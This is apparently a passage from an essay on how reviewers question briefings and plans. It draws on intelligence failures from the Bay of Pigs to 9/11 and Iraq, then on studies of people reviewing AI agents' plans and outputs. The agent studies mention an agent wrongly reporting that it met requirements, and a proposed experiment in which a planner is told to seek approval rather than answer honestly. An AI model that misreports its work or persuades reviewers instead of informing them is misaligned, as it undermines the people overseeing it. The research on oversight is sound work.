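A conversation may leave no record except the participants' memories. In the summer of 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft asked the acting director of the FBI, Thomas Pickard, whether there was intelligence about attacks in the United States. Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission that Pickard said no. Pickard said he had replied that he couldn't promise there would be no attacks there, although the reported threats were to targets abroad. Ashcroft assumed the FBI was taking the necessary steps and didn't ask what they were.

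Questions also have to reach someone who knows the answer and will give it. In June 2001, FBI agents in New York looked at surveillance photographs from a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and asked why the pictures had been taken, why the people in them were being followed, and where the other photographs were. The FBI analyst who had brought the pictures knew little, and she thought legal restrictions barred her from sharing some of what she did know.

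A CIA analyst in the room knew that one of the men, Khalid al Mihdhar, had a US visa. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing because he thought he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed the CIA analyst would speak up if he knew anything. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and became one of the hijackers. The CIA hadn't circulated its written reports on tracking him either.

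Dissents and caveats can also get lost in a long document. In October 2002, the agencies produced a 90-page National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. It was almost twice the usual length. The WMD Commission thought that the length encouraged officials to rely on the key judgments at the front, which had fewer caveats, and gave the impression that there was plenty of evidence. Readers of a phrase such as "most agencies believe" could also miss that the agency that disagreed knew the subject best.

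### What "a fair chance" meant

In February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, evaluated a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April and were defeated within three days. Before the invasion, nobody seems to have asked General David Gray, who had briefed the chiefs on the plan, to put a number on "fair". He reportedly said later that it had meant odds of about three in ten.

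The evaluation gives many reasons for doubt but does not state odds. The exiles had no training in landing from the sea, and their supplies would be inadequate against "moderate, determined resistance". The chiefs relied on second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight. Ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or on reinforcements.

But the chiefs also gave the initial landing a favourable overall assessment. Near the end of the document, they used "fair chance" again for the narrower goal of holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. A careful reader would therefore have had to ask what the chance referred to as well as how big it was.

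Five days after sending their evaluation, the chiefs met the CIA's director and agreed that a team of officers should assess the exiles' fighting ability. This was a sensible check, but it couldn't show what "fair" meant. Even a precise figure would have gone out of date, because the chiefs had evaluated a landing near the town of Trinidad and the planners later moved it to the Bay of Pigs. Gray gave his explanation after the defeat, when he had an obvious reason to remember being pessimistic.

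A single question about the wording of another CIA estimate exposed a disagreement about risk that the people who approved it had not noticed. In 1951, the agency's analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in a 1964 article that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

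Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, describes a more systematic test in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Twenty-three NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports saw sentences that differed only in how they expressed probability, and they gave each a percentage. They largely agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other phrases.

A written summary can prevent this confusion without the reader having to ask questions. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of phrases such as "very likely" in climate reports came closer to the scientists' intended meaning when percentages appeared beside the words. The hospital could require the planner to write "a 30% chance of finishing by Monday" instead of "a fair chance". Every reviewer would then know the planner's estimate, though the estimate might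 be wrong.

### The warning of 6 August 2001

In the spring and summer of 2001, Bush asked his briefers several times whether any of the terrorist threats they described pointed to the United States. The CIA responded with a written article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which he received on 6 August. It was the 36th item about Bin Ladin or his organisation, al Qaeda, in that year's briefs, and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

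Two of the analysts who worked on the article saw it as a chance to convey that the threat was current and serious. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that the article was historical. His reading is understandable, since most of the dated evidence is from 1997 to 1999 and the analysts never explicitly wrote that the threat was current. The recent evidence comes at the end and includes suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and a call to a US embassy in May about a group planning attacks with explosives.

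The last paragraph also says that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to Bin Ladin, which Bush remembered finding heartening. He could usefully have asked what they were. According to a note in the Commission's report, the figure included fundraising cases and eight investigations that the FBI had already closed, and it counted each person as a separate investigation.

The Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an al Qaeda attack in the United States again before 11 September. CIA director George Tenet took part in several more briefings but did not recall talking to Bush about the domestic threat.

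A wider group of officials received a similar daily document that usually contained less detail, to protect sources. The next day's edition repeated the alarming title of Bush's article without the most recent evidence for it, leaving out the hijackings, the surveillance in New York, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations.

More questions might not have prevented the attacks. The threat reports that summer contained few details of time, place or method, and most suggested targets overseas. But if the briefer had asked Bush to explain the article in his own words, as the doctors at the veterans' hospitals did with their patients, the analysts could have learned that he had taken their warning as an account of past events.

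### The "slam dunk" meeting

Sixteen months later, Bush did challenge his briefers. On 21 December 2002, Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, presented the evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have. Bush was unimpressed and asked whether this was "the best we've got", according to a passage from Woodward's book *Plan of Attack* quoted in Time. Tenet said the case was a "slam dunk", meaning a near certainty. Bush then asked how confident he was, and Tenet gave the same answer, according to The Washington Times's (2004) retelling of Woodward's account.

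Tenet gave a different account in CBS News' *George Tenet* (2007), saying he had meant that the CIA could put together a better case for the public. Woodward had described him rising from the couch and throwing his arms in the air, but Tenet said he never got up. In NPR's *Tenet Retraces the Path to War in Iraq* (2007), he called the remark "a passing comment".

Woodward and Tenet agree on more than this suggests. In a later book, quoted in National Review's *Dunk Context*, Woodward accepted that the meeting was about what the government could say publicly, and he thought Tenet had a strong argument that the remark did not cause the decision to go to war. But he argued that the public case could hardly be a slam dunk unless Tenet believed the secret intelligence was one too. Tenet has never denied believing that Iraq had the weapons.

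The published accounts rest on what the nine people in the room remembered or chose to tell. After the weapons were not found, Tenet had a reason to play down the remark and the White House had a reason to emphasise it. The New Republic's *Tenet, Bush, And "Slam Dunk"* quotes someone saying that officials typically decided together what to tell Woodward and prepared presidents for such interviews. Bush told Woodward that Tenet's assurance had been very important.

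Whichever account is right, asking Tenet how confident he was could not have revealed much about Iraq. The WMD Commission (2005) concluded that the agencies sincerely believed what they told the president, and people who sincerely believe something will say they are confident whether or not they are right. Tenet's answer may still have reassured Bush, as conversation with an AI reassured people in the consultancy experiments.

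In its letter, the commission recommended a different kind of questioning, which would force the agencies to explain how they had reached an assessment and what else might be true. The commission's findings suggest that Bush could have asked how many independent sources supported each claim and whether anyone had withdrawn or doubted any of them. The daily briefs had attributed information to several sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one, and had included claims from a known fabricator months after the agencies had circulated a warning about that person.

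Tenet told NPR that he "didn't see some questions asked" before the war, but also that the CIA perhaps should have presented more data to force some of those questions.

### How follow-up questions can inflate confidence

Follow-up questions can also distort what other readers think. If one official keeps asking about a subject, the agencies keep producing articles about it. The WMD Commission warned that other officials may then see the many reports and overestimate the subject's importance. It also thought that reading such articles every day could make people more certain than the evidence justified, especially because the titles were sometimes more alarming than the text.

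The commission based this judgment on documents and interviews, and did not measure anyone's confidence. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, explain that the commission's task was to examine the intelligence agencies, not policymakers' decisions.

The hospital could have the same problem if it circulated the planner's answers. If one reviewer asks ten questions about network speed and none about backups, colleagues who see only those answers may assume the network is the main risk. Each answer should therefore show who asked for it and whether it contains new evidence.

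Heuer also describes an experiment on how additional information affects the person who receives it. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts that a racing chart might contain about a horse. Each chose the 5 facts they considered most important, then the 10, 20 and 40 most important. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, using each amount of information in turn.

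On average, the eight handicappers' predictions were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5. Two improved, three got worse and three stayed about the same, but all eight became steadily more confident. With 5 facts, their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy.

This resembles drill-down, because the handicappers chose which details to see. But the experiment was very small, and later facts about a horse may mostly repeat what the first few imply, whereas one detail in a plan can change the verdict, as step 31 does for a reviewer who has read only as far as step 23. Reviewers could write down their risk estimate after the first few answers. If it keeps falling with each further answer, they should check whether any of those answers has ruled out a specific way of losing the records.

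## How people review the plans and work of AI agents

An AI agent also carries out what it proposes, whereas an intelligence briefer only reports what analysts believe, so the agent's user has several chances to stop it. Magentic-UI, the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, first shows a plan that the user can edit. While it works, the user can chat with it or take over the browser, and it asks for approval before any irreversible action. It finishes with an answer and a summary of how it got there.

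Many coding agents run in a terminal, a text-only window. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) write in *AgentClick* that the plan, the agent's reasoning and its logs all appear there in one stream. When they asked the coding agent Claude Code to plan the training of an image-recognition model, it stopped to ask which software framework to use before showing the later steps. Their tool shows the whole plan as cards labelled by type of action, and the user can rewrite, reorder or delete any step before the agent starts. A label such as "file operation" would make step 23 of the hospital's plan easier to spot, though the reviewer would still have to connect it with step 31. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on three tasks but don't test whether it helps people catch more faults.

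Most of the experiments on agents test review after the work is finished, when the reviewer has files and screenshots to check but can no longer prevent harm.

### Editing plans before the agent starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human review before an agent started and while it worked. The 248 participants used an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting an alarm. Three of the six original plans had faults. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked.

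Editing didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust. With or without it, they were right about half the time, mainly because they trusted most plans, whether sound or faulty. The share of each group that gave the right verdict was 75–97% on sound plans but only 3–27% on faulty ones.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much people misplaced their trust. The researchers counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan scored below 5 out of 5 for quality, but people had good reason to trust the faulty credit-card plan, because the agent got the right result from it in 78% of fully automatic runs.

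Editing also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7. Editing helped with the currency task, though, where the original plan put two transactions into one step but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got the right result from that plan, compared with 10–13% of people who could edit it. But people who can't tell a good plan from a bad one sometimes make the good one worse. The alarm task succeeded 89–95% of the time with the original plan and 75–82% when people could edit it.

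Of the 121 people who could edit, 17 approved all six plans unchanged. People probably do this more often in ordinary use, because these participants had just taken a tutorial on editing and earned a small bonus for each good plan. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

People who could edit the plans were less confident in them than people in the fully automatic group, whereas many users of what-if tools became more confident. Unlike the what-if users, the people who could edit plans got no sign that their changes had improved anything.

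Correcting the agent as it worked helped most with a travel task, in which the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Letting people correct its actions raised its success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. Reviewing the plan couldn't have prevented this error, because the plan was sound. Across the whole experiment, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 runs in which it worked from a top-rated plan. Approving a plan still doesn't guarantee that an agent will carry it out correctly, although current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5.

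In the study by He and colleagues, participants could rewrite a step in the agent's plan but couldn't ask the agent why it was there, so the study didn't test questioning.

### A sensible process with a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave tasks to Magentic-UI and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six affected participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

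The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two people noticed. Prices also varied from day to day, and the three people who wanted to allow for this chose different methods, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Other participants changed their goals when they saw partial results, for example by adding dishes to a food order after seeing the menu.

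In the second study, which compared three ways of condensing an agent's record, people who accepted a wrong answer often gave explanations such as "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page, do the right calculation and still get the wrong answer because it used one wrong price. The process looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so how it looks is weak evidence either way. The hospital's plan has the same problem, because copying the records, retiring the old storage and testing the new system sounds like a sensible way to move data.

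For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. In the table, Hedges' g expresses each difference in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

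| Result | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

These figures imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They scored slightly higher with the new display only because they rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when using the ordinary record. So people caught no more errors with the new display, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

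The display's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A summary of the hospital's plan could mislead in the same way if it showed a tick beside "records remain recoverable" based only on the planner's claim.

Because the study had only twelve participants, its data are compatible with the new display making people anywhere from moderately less accurate to much more accurate. The time saving could be due to chance. The confidence result is only just statistically significant, and it rests on 11 missed errors per display. The study also doesn't test questioning, because the researchers removed the chat from both versions. Three participants said they would have liked to ask the agent about its reasons.

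### Diagrams that reveal a missing link

Showing people a diagram of the agent's work produced a larger benefit. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns an agent's finished run into a diagram, with boxes for operations and arrows for the connections between them. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review runs that contained an error. In every session, people saw a chat window with a list of completed steps and the agent's final reply, and in some sessions they also saw the diagram.

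People answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the diagram and 57% without it. They correctly judged that the task had failed in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

| Error in the run | Noticed without the diagram | Noticed with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
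| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent read a list of old customer reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when an error changed the diagram's shape, for example by leaving out a branch or sending it to the wrong place. It couldn't show how well the agent had done a step, so the box for screening CVs looked the same whether the agent had screened them well or badly. The hospital's fault would change the shape, since no arrow would lead from the test of the new copy to the deletion of the old backups. But a reviewer might still overlook this, because the missing arrow in the customer-review task was easy to overlook even with the diagram.

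Every run contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment can't show whether the diagram caused false alarms. The diagram also let people open each step's inputs and outputs, so people didn't have the same information in the two conditions. The study included a chat window but didn't test conversation. Wu and colleagues describe people inspecting outputs and the diagram and comparing sources, but not questioning the agent about its work.

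People who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Comparing sources seems to have helped, but people were not randomly assigned to these methods, so more careful people may have done more comparing.

### Checks that couldn't find the fault

For each of the 71 silent defects in the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards fixing it.

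| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two stages. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check the code without telling it what to look for. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

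Participants caught more defects after seeing their first results, although they made extra checks about as often as before. The number of questions a reviewer asks is therefore a poor measure of how well they review.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its automatic checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference may be much smaller. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who reviews a reliable planner, because most faulty plans will follow a long series of good ones. The hospital could occasionally give its reviewers a plan with a known fault and tell them afterwards whether they caught it.

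### Long plans, hidden assumptions and changing standards

Asking questions can make a long plan easier to review if the reviewer has a specific concern. Someone who asks which steps delete data can skip most of the 40 steps in the hospital's plan.

Interfaces need to show an agent's unstated assumptions more clearly by default, because people can't ask about an assumption they haven't noticed. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called Sidecar, which lists decisions that the user's request didn't specify while the main agent works, such as how to calculate the number of dishes a party needs. The user can ask Sidecar about these decisions in a separate chat, which doesn't affect the main agent's work unless the user passes something on to that agent.

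Pu and colleagues asked sixteen people to create videos or web tools using an AI agent, with and without Sidecar. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's page with Sidecar and 35% without it. Sidecar helped them notice gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the task. The study measured attention and participants' own reports, but not whether they caught more errors.

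An AI-written list of assumptions will also be incomplete, and a reviewer who treats it as complete may stop looking for anything else. Sun and colleagues took records of real coding sessions, cut them off just before the user objected to something, and asked AI monitors to identify the decision that the user would want to check. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, even with evidence linked to its source. The researchers also describe five research projects in which such evidence guided a user's review, but they didn't test whether it makes people's verdicts more accurate.

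Questions are especially useful when the reviewer's standards change during the review. For example, a reviewer might realise halfway through that the emergency department will need patient records all weekend. They can then ask which steps would make the records unavailable. A fixed summary might omit this information because its author didn't know it mattered.

The default display matters more when time is short, because thinking of a question and checking the answer both take time. Pu and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Many found the running record of an agent's reasoning too hard to follow, so providing such a record doesn't ensure that people can use it.

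### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a fixed summary with free questioning on the same agent plans. Researchers could do this by collecting 12 sound plans from a real planner and inserting one fault into each of six. Some faults should be visible in a single step, and others only in the order of two steps. A few should depend on a fact that reviewers know but that isn't available to the planner, such as the cancellation of a backup service. They would then randomly assign reviewers to four groups, all with the full list of steps and the same time limit.

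| Group | What reviewers get besides the steps | What the group would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | One page of text | How well people do without questions |
| Live questions | The same page and a chat with the planner | Whether questioning improves judgment |
| Borrowed questions | The same page and a transcript of another reviewer's chat | Whether choosing the questions matters |
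| Risk summary | A page that lists irreversible steps, the checks before them and the plan's assumptions | Whether a better page does as well as a chat |

This design extends the three-group experiment that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc proposed for checking an AI's answers. Reviewers would approve or reject each plan, explain any fault they found, and estimate the probability that the plan was faulty. Researchers could then measure how many faults reviewers caught for the right reason, how many sound plans they rejected, and how well calibrated their probability estimates were.

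Every plan should appear equally often in all four groups, because some faults are much harder to find than others. In the coding experiment, the share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than most of those on agents so far. If questioning raised the share of faults caught from 50% to 60%, each group would need about 390 verdicts on faulty plans to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take 65 people per group, each judging six faulty plans. About 100 per group would be safer, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, which had 24 wrong answers per display, the same improvement would have meant catching two or three more errors.

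If half the plans are faulty, reviewers will probably be more suspicious than they are at work. A second version of the study should therefore make faults rare, though this would require many more plans. The researchers should also tell the planner to answer honestly in some sessions and to win approval in others. Questioning might help reviewers in the honest sessions and mislead them in the rest, and an average over both would hide the difference.
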